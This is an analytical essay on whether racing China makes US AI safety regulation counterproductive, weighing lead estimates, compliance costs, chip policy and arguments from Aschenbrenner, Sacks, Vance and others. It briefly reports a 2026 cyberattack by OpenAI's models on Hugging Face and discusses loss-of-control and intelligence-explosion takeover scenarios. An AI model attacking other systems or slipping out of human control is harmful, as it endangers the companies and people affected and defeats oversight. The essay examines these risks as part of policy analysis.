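# Does competition with China make AI safety regulation at home counterproductive?

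## The argument and the people who make it

In American debates about AI, the race argument is the claim that US safety regulation does more harm than good because the country is racing China to build the most capable AI. Safety regulation means legal duties on AI developers meant to prevent severe harm, from publishing safety plans to needing approval before release. Supporters of regulation worry about large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system pursuing aims they did not intend. Their proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

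In September 2026 the president used the race argument to answer the AI industry itself. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. The Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July cyberattack by OpenAI's models on another AI company, Hugging Face. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

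Donald Trump disagreed. When reporters in Ireland asked him the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he allowed for some regulation, without saying what, and wanted to keep the United States ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On 14 September he wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. China's foreign ministry criticized the calls for a slowdown that same day, which is evidence against his claim, though a spokesman's statement is weak evidence of what Beijing hopes for.

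In June, David Sacks linked regulation to defeat more clearly. Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI "czar" and now co-chairs a White House council on science and technology, warned that the United States could lose the race if it had an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported an estimate that the country was only six to nine months ahead.

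### Four premises

Neither man spelled out a whole argument. Trump's slogan is about the prize and Sacks's warning is about the price of rules. With the unspoken steps written in, it goes like this:

1. The United States and China are racing to build the most capable AI, and the American lead is small.
2. Whoever wins gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. Safety rules would cost the United States its lead.
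4. A Chinese win would be worse than the dangers the rules remove.

A lead is the time by which one country's best models are ahead of the other's. Winning is harder to define. Companies can outsell their rivals for a few years without gaining anything permanent. People who speak of a finishing line usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. In the strongest versions of the argument, the winner gains a decisive advantage, so that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. Trump has not said whether he means anything like that.

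The last premise is a comparison, and speakers often give only one side of it. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." A safety rule, however, trades a somewhat higher chance of Chinese killer robots for a somewhat lower chance of killer robots that nobody controls. Most Americans would probably share Cruz's preference, but it doesn't settle whether that trade is worth making. Cruz himself seems to accept this. He is also working on a bipartisan bill against catastrophic biological and nuclear risks from AI, so he can't believe that every safety rule would make the US lose the race.

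Phillips lists two other objections to regulation that circulate among Republicans, neither of which depends on China. One is that Congress is too slow and too fond of red tape to regulate something that changes this fast. The other is that the fears about AI are overblown; Trump has called them a "hoax". This second objection is hard to reconcile with the race argument. If AI will soon be powerful enough to give one great power lasting superiority over another, it will also be powerful enough to do a lot of damage by accident or in the wrong hands. Someone could consistently hold both views by supposing that such systems will be reliably obedient as well as powerful, but that is a technical prediction that needs its own defense.

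### Costly, futile or counterproductive

The premises can support three different conclusions about a rule, and the debate slides between them all the time.

A rule is *costly* if it takes money, staff or time from developers. Nearly every rule is costly in this sense, including the ones nobody wants to repeal, and would be even without a foreign rival. Cost alone is therefore little basis for choosing a policy.

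A rule is *futile* if it leaves the total danger unchanged. If American law keeps a dangerous model off the market but a Chinese company releases an equally dangerous one six months later, the law has only delayed the danger. This conclusion holds as long as China eventually reaches the same capability, even if it doesn't get there first and nobody gains a decisive advantage.

A rule is *counterproductive* if it raises the total danger that it was meant to lower. This is the conclusion the race argument needs, and a little notation shows how much it takes to get there. Say a rule removes an amount of danger *r*. Say it also raises the probability of a Chinese win by *p*, and a Chinese win would be worse than an American one by *h*, measured on the same scale as *r*. Then the rule is counterproductive only if

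*p* × *h* > *r*.

A rule that raises the chance of a Chinese win by one percentage point is counterproductive only if a Chinese win would be more than a hundred times as bad as the danger the rule removes. If the rule raises the chance by twenty points, the threshold falls to five times as bad. The increase in the chance of a Chinese win, *p*, depends on the size of the American lead and the delay the rule causes. The harm of a Chinese win, *h*, depends on how much the winner gains and what the Chinese government would do with it. Either factor can be close to zero, in which case the argument fails for that rule however large the other is.

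The inequality also shows why "regulation" is too broad a term here. A duty to publish a safety plan and a duty to wait for a license have very different values of *p*, and probably of *r*. House Speaker Mike Johnson came close to making this point in September. Superville and Tang reported that he told interviewers AI needs "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", and that the United States must not lose its edge over China. His position is coherent, but it is about which rules to have.

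### A lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most developed case for staying ahead of China in his essay series Situational Awareness, published in June 2024. He expects AGI to set off an intelligence explosion, in which automated AI researchers make years of progress in months and superintelligence follows. He thinks a country with a lead of one to three years at that point would have as large a military advantage over its rivals as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He regards a treaty to prevent such a race as "fanciful".

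Aschenbrenner holds that the race is real, that winning it is decisive, and that a Chinese win would be terrible because superintelligence could let a dictatorship make itself permanent. But a good part of his reason for wanting a lead is safety. He expects moments when developers don't know whether they can trust the next system. It would then be sensible to wait, perhaps for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or to move a large share of their computing power to alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He thinks a country two years ahead can "cash in" part of its lead this way, while one only two months ahead has no margin and will race on regardless.

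A six-month delay would cut a two-year lead to eighteen months, but it would leave at most three months of the six to nine that Sacks said the United States had in June 2026. This supports the race argument up to a point, since a country with such a small lead should be careful how it uses it and shouldn't waste it on slow paperwork. It also means that someone has to be able to use the lead when the time comes. If American companies are racing each other as well as China, a company that stops to check its work falls behind the others, and the national lead does nothing for safety. Aschenbrenner recognizes this in *The Project*, a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he writes that competition could push all the companies to race through the dangerous period, and that they would have to coordinate to slow down. He doesn't trust their promises alone to achieve that.

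In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner hardly argues at all that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. He sees theft as the main threat to that lead. He thought security at the American companies was so poor that China could simply steal the key algorithms or the weights (trained parameters) of a finished model. (A developer who publishes a model's weights has released an open-weight model, which anyone can run or alter.) His remedy is to lock down the laboratories, which means more control over them.

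In his chapter on China, he discusses regulation mainly in two places. One is a complaint that American power plants spend a decade in environmental review and permitting, while China in ten years added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The complaint is serious but unrelated to AI safety law, since a government could speed up permits for power lines and also require safety tests of models. The other is an aside, where he says that China might get to superintelligence first if it stole the weights of an automated AI researcher and then applied less caution than the United States, "both good caution, and unreasonable regulation and delay". Here he does suggest that regulation could lose the United States its lead, but only in half a sentence and only if the theft has already happened.

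His actual objection to regulation, in Situational Awareness, is that plans to license frontier models, set safety standards, or give academics a public computing cloud all make a "category error". They treat superintelligence as a product to regulate, when he thinks it should be treated like nuclear weapons. In his view, regulation might work if AI develops slowly, but in an intelligence explosion the situation would change every week. Officials would face choices such as whether to delay the next training run by three months because the safety measurements are ambiguous, while intelligence reports say that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks a bureaucracy that takes years to agree on a standard can't make decisions like that.

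Aschenbrenner instead expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture tied to the Defense Department, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are. The core researchers would move to a secure site and accept heavy vetting and constant monitoring. He calls this mainly a prediction, though he also calls the project "the only sane" option. It would put the companies under far more government control than the licensing schemes he dismisses. His essays argue against *relying* on regulation, and anyone who cites them as a case for leaving AI companies alone is using his premises about the race while ignoring his conclusion.

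Aschenbrenner's forecast has been half right so far. He predicted that frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would bring in the national security state. By September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face had frightened the heads of the companies, who asked for oversight, but the president turned them down. The forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong.

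### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the idea of a government project reached Congress in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The report's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI.

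Two recommendations came with it. Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. The secretary of defense should give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American manufacturers fill first. A supplier must deliver a DX order before an ordinary one, even if the ordinary customer has waited longer.

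The recommendation says nothing about safety rules. The commissioners proposed to win through purchasing and priority access to supplies, and the government could adopt their whole program while also licensing every frontier model. The recommendation therefore supports the race argument only by claiming that there is a race and a prize for winning it, and it offers little evidence of the race. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for support for that claim in the report and, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), objected that it offers none. The commissioners show that China wants to lead in AI, which few people doubt, but not that its government has set out to build AGI. Lovely's criticism is about the evidence in one document, and China might still be racing. But a proposal to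 copy the Manhattan Project should include some proof that China has a rival project.

Congress had not created the program by the end of 2025. The administration's closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for scientific discovery. AGI is not the mission's stated goal, and private companies still build the American frontier models.

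### Regulation as the way to lose

Aschenbrenner and the Commission did not attack regulation, but Vice President JD Vance made that attack the main theme of his speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warns that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and that restrictions would favor the dominant companies, and he credits the American lead to "an open regulatory environment". Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, reported the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

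Vance chose odd examples for that purpose: the Digital Services Act, a European law on online content, and the GDPR, the European law on personal data. He said that the GDPR loads small firms with endless legal costs and has led some to block European users altogether. This may well be true, and it is evidence that regulation can be costly, but neither law has much to do with preventing an AI catastrophe.

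Later in the speech, Vance alluded to China without naming it. He said that authoritarian regimes sell subsidized cameras and telecoms equipment abroad, and that partnering with them means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". This was advice to other governments about whose technology to buy. He also said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, which hints at the race argument, but in Paris he never claimed that American safety rules would put China ahead.

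Vance came much closer to making the full argument three months later, in an interview in Rome that the *New York Times* published on 21 May 2025. The columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China (the People's Republic of China, or P.R.C.) did not. His reply contains nearly the whole argument: the race, the lasting prize and the comparison of evils. But he posed it as a question, after saying he was unsure, and he was talking about halting development. The argument is strongest against a pause, and his remark has no implications for a duty to report accidents.

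Sacks was the official who applied the argument to regulation in general. At a conference in Washington in June 2025, he said that Trump had directed him to win the AI race and that the "repercussions would be significant" if America lost, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that he also warned the audience about overregulation and put China perhaps three to six months behind. The Senate was then considering a plan to withhold broadband money from states that enforced AI regulation during the next ten years. A few weeks later senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan, so the race argument did not persuade even the president's own party to keep it.

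Sacks objects mostly to delay. Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that sets up a voluntary government review of advanced models. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, and the final text allowed 30. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying new models (MLex, *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*, 2026). In September he said that product liability should discipline AI developers, rather than an approval regime (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). But liability is still law, and because it makes a company pay for the harm its product does, a company that fears a ruinous lawsuit will also delay releases.

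When Amodei and the others asked for a slower pace, he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that safety was up to the developers and that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He also wrote, in a post that Superville and Tang quote, that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". Perhaps he meant this as a dare. If he meant it literally, he gave up the race argument, because a voluntary slowdown by the leading American companies would shrink the lead over China as much as a compulsory one of the same length.

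The administration has been similarly flexible about pace. It stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, as Scribner recalls, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In his 14 September post about winning, Trump also boasted that his government had stopped AI "people" from doing bad or potentially bad things.

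## Whether the two countries are racing, and what winning would bring

Two parties are racing if each is trying to reach the same goal before the other. Rivals in an ordinary market aren't racing in this sense. Airbus and Boeing have competed for airline orders for half a century, and neither expects to reach a point after which the other can no longer sell airplanes.

The leading American AI companies are in a race. OpenAI and Meta have both named superintelligence as a goal, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. These companies would be racing each other even if China had no AI industry. Their race is a poor argument against regulation, because a rule that binds all of them leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged.

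The race argument assumes that China is racing too, and towards the same goal. The headline of The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) continues "but U.S. companies are". American officials often use "race" more loosely. The Wire China observed that the Trump administration seemed fairly skeptical of AGI and cared more about keeping American AI technology dominant in the world. That is commercial rivalry between countries. A country that loses a market can win it back, so it doesn't have to accept a higher risk of catastrophe to avoid losing one.

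### What China is trying to build

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). The Chinese government's "AI Plus" program of August 2025 supports his account. It sets targets for how widely people and firms use AI, above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but no date for matching human intelligence.

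Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, found far less of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. The industry's motive for promoting the story is a reason to check it, though it may still be true.

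The strongest evidence that China isn't racing to superintelligence may be that several of its best models, including those of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are open-weight. A government that expected superintelligence to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to let its leading developers publish their models for Americans to download. The US government hasn't acted as if it were in such a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

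There is also evidence of Chinese interest in AGI, most of it about companies. Brookings names two exceptions to the general Chinese lack of interest, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. Neither firm is marginal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Wu had made AGI Alibaba's primary objective. In September 2025, Wu told a company conference that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the final goal. NBC News reported the following month that some people in the United States had noticed the new Chinese talk of superintelligence.

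Some Chinese companies are racing but, as far as outsiders can tell, the Chinese state is not. The difference matters because only the state could pool the country's chips, direct its power supply and keep the results secret. It could decide to do so later. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that he expected China to be a formidable adversary "if and when" the Communist Party mobilizes for AGI. On that view, premise 1 is a forecast of what Beijing will do. Rendall and colleagues think American behavior could make that forecast come true, because China may feel compelled to start racing if the idea of a race takes hold.

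### How large the lead is

A country can be close behind without racing. In June 2026, Sacks estimated that China was six to nine months behind. That spring, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US government, had similarly found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI's method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

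*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ)).

The testers ran the models on tasks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They then worked out the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, on a scale where a model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. DeepSeek's model scored about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had more than ten times the odds of DeepSeek's model of solving a given task, so it would succeed more than nine times in ten on tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

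DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of only two months. Most of the disagreement is about which tests to use. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model solved 97 percent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44 and 78 percent, and on hacking problems 32 and 71 percent. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions, and both are much harder with a private test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by more on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months).

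Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a public ranking of chatbots and cost 40 percent less. The headline was premature, because K3 was still far behind in hacking ability. A week later, Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent on this measure in a British and American study, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models. K3's score is a rough estimate, because CAISI had only one benchmark of 41 tasks for it, but bad luck with the tasks is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

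The latest figures are smaller than CAISI's. In Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a publicly available closed model had first scored as high 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until another open-weight model scores higher. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can finish.

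These last three figures compare open models with closed ones, and they measure the gap between the countries only because the best open models are Chinese. The true lead would be smaller than these figures if China had a closed model better than its open ones, though harder private tests would probably show a larger lead. Three to eight months seems a reasonable range for late 2026, so premise 1's second claim, that the lead is small, is much better supported than its first.

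None of the figures covers unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Unreleased models matter most for the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner describes, because a company would use its best system for AI research before selling it.

Benchmark scores also leave out computing power. The German broadcaster DW reported in July that Chinese companies, facing American curbs on advanced chips, had concentrated on "good enough" open models. Brookings cites a projection that American spending on AI computing will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. If two countries have equally good models and one has five times the chips, it can run five times as many automated researchers. But if China adopts AI faster across its economy, in factories and hospitals for example, it might get more out of a model that is three months older.

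We also can't infer from a lag how fast the follower would advance without a leader. Reproducing a result is easier than achieving it first, especially when the leader sells access to its models and a rival can learn from their answers. So a country can stay three months behind for years without ever being able to take the lead within three months.

### The rules Chinese developers already face

Sacks warned that America could lose the race if an agency had to approve models before release. Chinese developers already face something close to that. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials test the model before it launches. A technical standard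 from February 2024 requires the company, for example, to write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those in a test. Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a visible mark and a hidden one in the file.

China already has rules on AI, as the full headline of Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* says, but they are hardly the ones those leaders want. The assessment mainly checks for political content the government forbids, then for discrimination and violations of privacy or copyright. The 2024 standard mentions AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps someone make biological weapons, but sets no test for these dangers. A government framework on AI safety discusses loss of control at more length but is not binding. The Interim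 Measures exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public, and a loss of control might well begin in such systems.

These rules are therefore weak evidence that Beijing would regulate catastrophic risk. They do count against the idea that requiring approval before release would destroy an AI industry, since Chinese companies narrowed the gap under that requirement. But they might have narrowed it faster without the requirement, and testing for forbidden speech may take less time than testing for dangerous abilities.

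A better sign of Chinese caution came from the company Moonshot, which said when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The model remained strong at ordinary programming. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on realistic programming tasks. That put it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4.

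It is less clear how much safety Moonshot gained. Removing material from a model's training data is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, warned in July that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. But someone with the right data could also train the missing skill back in. Still, Moonshot gave up part of a dangerous ability without losing its position, even though it was the follower and supposedly had every reason to skimp on safety.

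### What the winner would get

Aschenbrenner says a lead of one to three years in AI would be as great a military advantage as the coalition's technology was against Iraq in the Gulf War. His comparison depends on a mechanism that Amadori and colleagues also find in other writers. AI systems would take over AI research, and the leader's progress would speed up first, so its advantage in ability would grow even if its lead in months didn't. The leader would then use its AI to design new weapons and run the factories that make them. Eventually it could disarm its rival, or threaten to, with little harm to itself.

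Aschenbrenner thinks that in a fast intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If automated researchers fit ten years of progress into one, a country three months behind would be two and a half years behind at the old pace. He also thinks the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", because better sensors would help find hidden missiles and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

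James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees. As Rendall and colleagues summarize him, countermeasures could thwart such schemes, and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The defender has the easier job, because an attacker must find and destroy almost every missile at nearly the same moment. The defender needs only a few to survive, and can add decoys, move its launchers or build more of them. Fearon and other skeptics also point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. A superintelligence might design an interceptor quickly, but a factory would have to be built before thousands could be made.

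Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can know whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They write that people who speculate about this might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. They may be right, but this uncertainty doesn't support Aschenbrenner's confidence either. Fearon seems to have the better case if the lead is a matter of months, because armies and factories would barely change in that time. His case would be weaker after several years of one-sided progress.

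Espionage is another reason to doubt that a lead would last. Rendall and colleagues report that some writers think it could make any advantage short-lived. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because he thinks American laboratories are easy to rob, and the lasting advantage he predicts depends on securing them first. But espionage would erase a lead most easily when progress is slow, because a stolen model soon becomes outdated if models improve every week. The thief would also need enough chips to run it.

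The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, published a commentary asking how a six-month gap would put the winner in a categorically different position. In the mildest version of premise 2, the winner only sells more AI, grows faster and has somewhat better weapons for a while. This version is probably true, but it isn't enough to support the race argument. The harm of a Chinese win, *h* in the inequality, would then be recoverable, so a rule that prevented even a small chance of catastrophe could easily be worth it.

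The Gulf War version would make *h* very large, but it requires a lead of years, which neither country has. With a lead of three to eight months, the race argument needs the strongest version, in which being a few months ahead at the right moment brings a decisive advantage despite countermeasures and theft. That requires an intelligence explosion so fast that neither theft nor the time it takes to build factories erases the lead. Anyone who expects such an explosion should also expect developers to hand AI research over to systems they have had only weeks to check, so the danger of losing control, which is part of *r*, would also be greatest.

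## How much lead safety rules would cost, and how much danger they would remove

American AI can harm Americans whatever China does, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026). The United States had reason to pass the Clean Air Act without waiting for China to pass one, because smoke from American power plants makes Americans ill. In the same way, Sunstein argues, whether to create an agency to protect Americans from AI-assisted hacking depends mostly on domestic considerations. He also warns that a rule against AI cyberattacks could backfire if it held back the AI systems that defend against them.

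Commenting on the essay, Matt Reardon objected that the current debate is about different rules, ones strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future). Those rules restrict the same work that might let one country win everything, so their value depends on what China does.

Reardon is right about the cost of such rules, but their benefit depends only partly on China. If a rule stops an American company from losing control of a model in 2027, it has prevented that disaster, even if a Chinese company could cause another in 2028. The benefit of a rule against helping terrorists build biological weapons depends much more on China, because a terrorist refused by an American model may be able to download an equally capable Chinese one a few months later.

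### From published plans to speed limits

The laws and bills of late 2026 differ greatly in how long they could delay a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. A company can write the plan while it trains the model, and it reports incidents after they happen, so these laws should cause hardly any delay.

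Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House is moving faster, having given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors take up staff time, but development can continue while they work.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is the "FDA for AI" that Sacks warned about, but Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The administration used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model in June, and Fortune (2026) reported that an official said any later model above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Much of the delay that the bill would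 cause therefore already exists.

A 30-day review before release, as in Trump's voluntary scheme, would equal 11 to 17 percent of a six-to-nine-month lead. But the company could keep using the unreleased model for its own research. The armed forces needn't wait either, since government agencies can arrange access before the public release, as Wilson (2024) pointed out in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*. Chinese developers who learn by querying American models would have to wait, so a release rule might even lengthen the lead. However, the rule would do little to prevent a loss of control that begins inside the laboratory.

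The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Such limits could shrink the lead far more than the other measures would, depending on how strict they are. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect after 18 months.

### What compliance costs

Wilson estimated in 2024 that a good set of tests before release would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the $191 million spent training Google's Gemini. The blogger Scott Alexander made a fuller estimate in 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test frontier models, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company doing similar work. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would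 add a thousandth at most to that cost.

People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total cost of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the demands he expected next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. By his count, the United States had about ten times China's computing power. With 2 percent higher costs, it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best.

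Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of that advantage, a 2 percent cost shortens it by log₁₀(1.02), or 0.0086, of one to two years, which is three to six days. If his estimate is ten times too low and the true cost is 20 percent, the loss is one to two months.

Rohit Krishnan thinks Scott Alexander could well be wrong by that much. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he agrees with most of Alexander's points but denies that a company can keep safety work separate from everything else. He argues that compliance slows decisions throughout the organization and may put off the young researchers labs most want to hire. For example, he says Facebook's legal department, with about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, strains the business far more than its 2.5 percent share of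 the staff suggests. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008.

Krishnan is right that money is a poor measure of delay, because a company that must wait 30 days loses 30 days however rich it is. But he doesn't measure the friction either, and he concedes that Facebook presumably employs its many lawyers because they prevent more trouble than they cause. Alexander's 1 percent estimate already includes a tenfold markup for friction. Friction seems unlikely to raise the cost another tenfold for disclosure laws, which mostly cover work that Krishnan says the major developers do anyway, but it quite possibly would for a licensing system, which Alexander's estimate doesn't cover.

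Alexander worries more about laws such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires any institution that uses AI to make decisions to check yearly for discrimination. The burden falls on schools, hospitals and small firms, and he thinks China hopes to win by using AI more widely. He may be right about Colorado, but its law isn't safety regulation in the sense used here, and repealing it wouldn't require repealing SB 53.

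In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor in China, goes further and argues that deregulation doesn't build competitive strength at all. Abiri holds that AI spreads too quickly for a burst of unregulated development to produce a lasting lead, and that good rules often help an industry. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" where firms test products under supervision, which cut the time to authorization by 40 percent compared with the usual procedure. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

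Both examples compare a better regulator with a worse one. They don't show that a company gets to market sooner with a review than without one, so they weaken premise 3 but don't refute it. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules place a real burden on companies. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

Abiri's most relevant example is Baidu, the Chinese search company, which had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed their security assessment. He uses it to show that China regulates too, but it is also good evidence for Sacks's worry, because a six-month delay would use up most or all of the American lead. Most of the leading Chinese models later passed the assessment within weeks, once developers knew what documents to submit. A new approval system is probably slowest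 at the start, which is a reason to set one up before the lead matters most.

### Chips and theft

Changes in chip policy could reduce the United States' lead far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if it also sold China advanced chips, only about twice as much.

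By the same conversion, a fall from ten times to twice equals a loss of 8 to 17 months of lead. The comparison is rough, because the projections are for new chips and the loss would take years to build up. But even a small part of that loss would exceed the three to six days that Alexander's 2 percent implies. Sacks worked to loosen the export controls while warning that regulation could make the United States lose the race.

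Defenders of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep China from developing its own chips. Alexander answers that China will develop them anyway. Abiri doubts that export controls achieve much, because DeepSeek built a strong model with restricted chips. If he is right, the controls can't keep the United States far ahead, whether or not it regulates safety.

Safety rules could also help protect the lead from theft. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure the weights of unreleased models. Krishnan replies that the companies already guard weights worth billions, and that Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them. The benefit is probably small so far. It would be much larger if AI systems come to do AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects, because a thief who copied the weights could then run the same automated researchers.

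### A wait between one model and the next

A rule that deliberately slows development is a harder test. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would do this. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with roughly an employee's access to the company. The government could also block dangerous training runs and releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

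The most novel part is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. His own company had been asking Congress for much less. In October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticized a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

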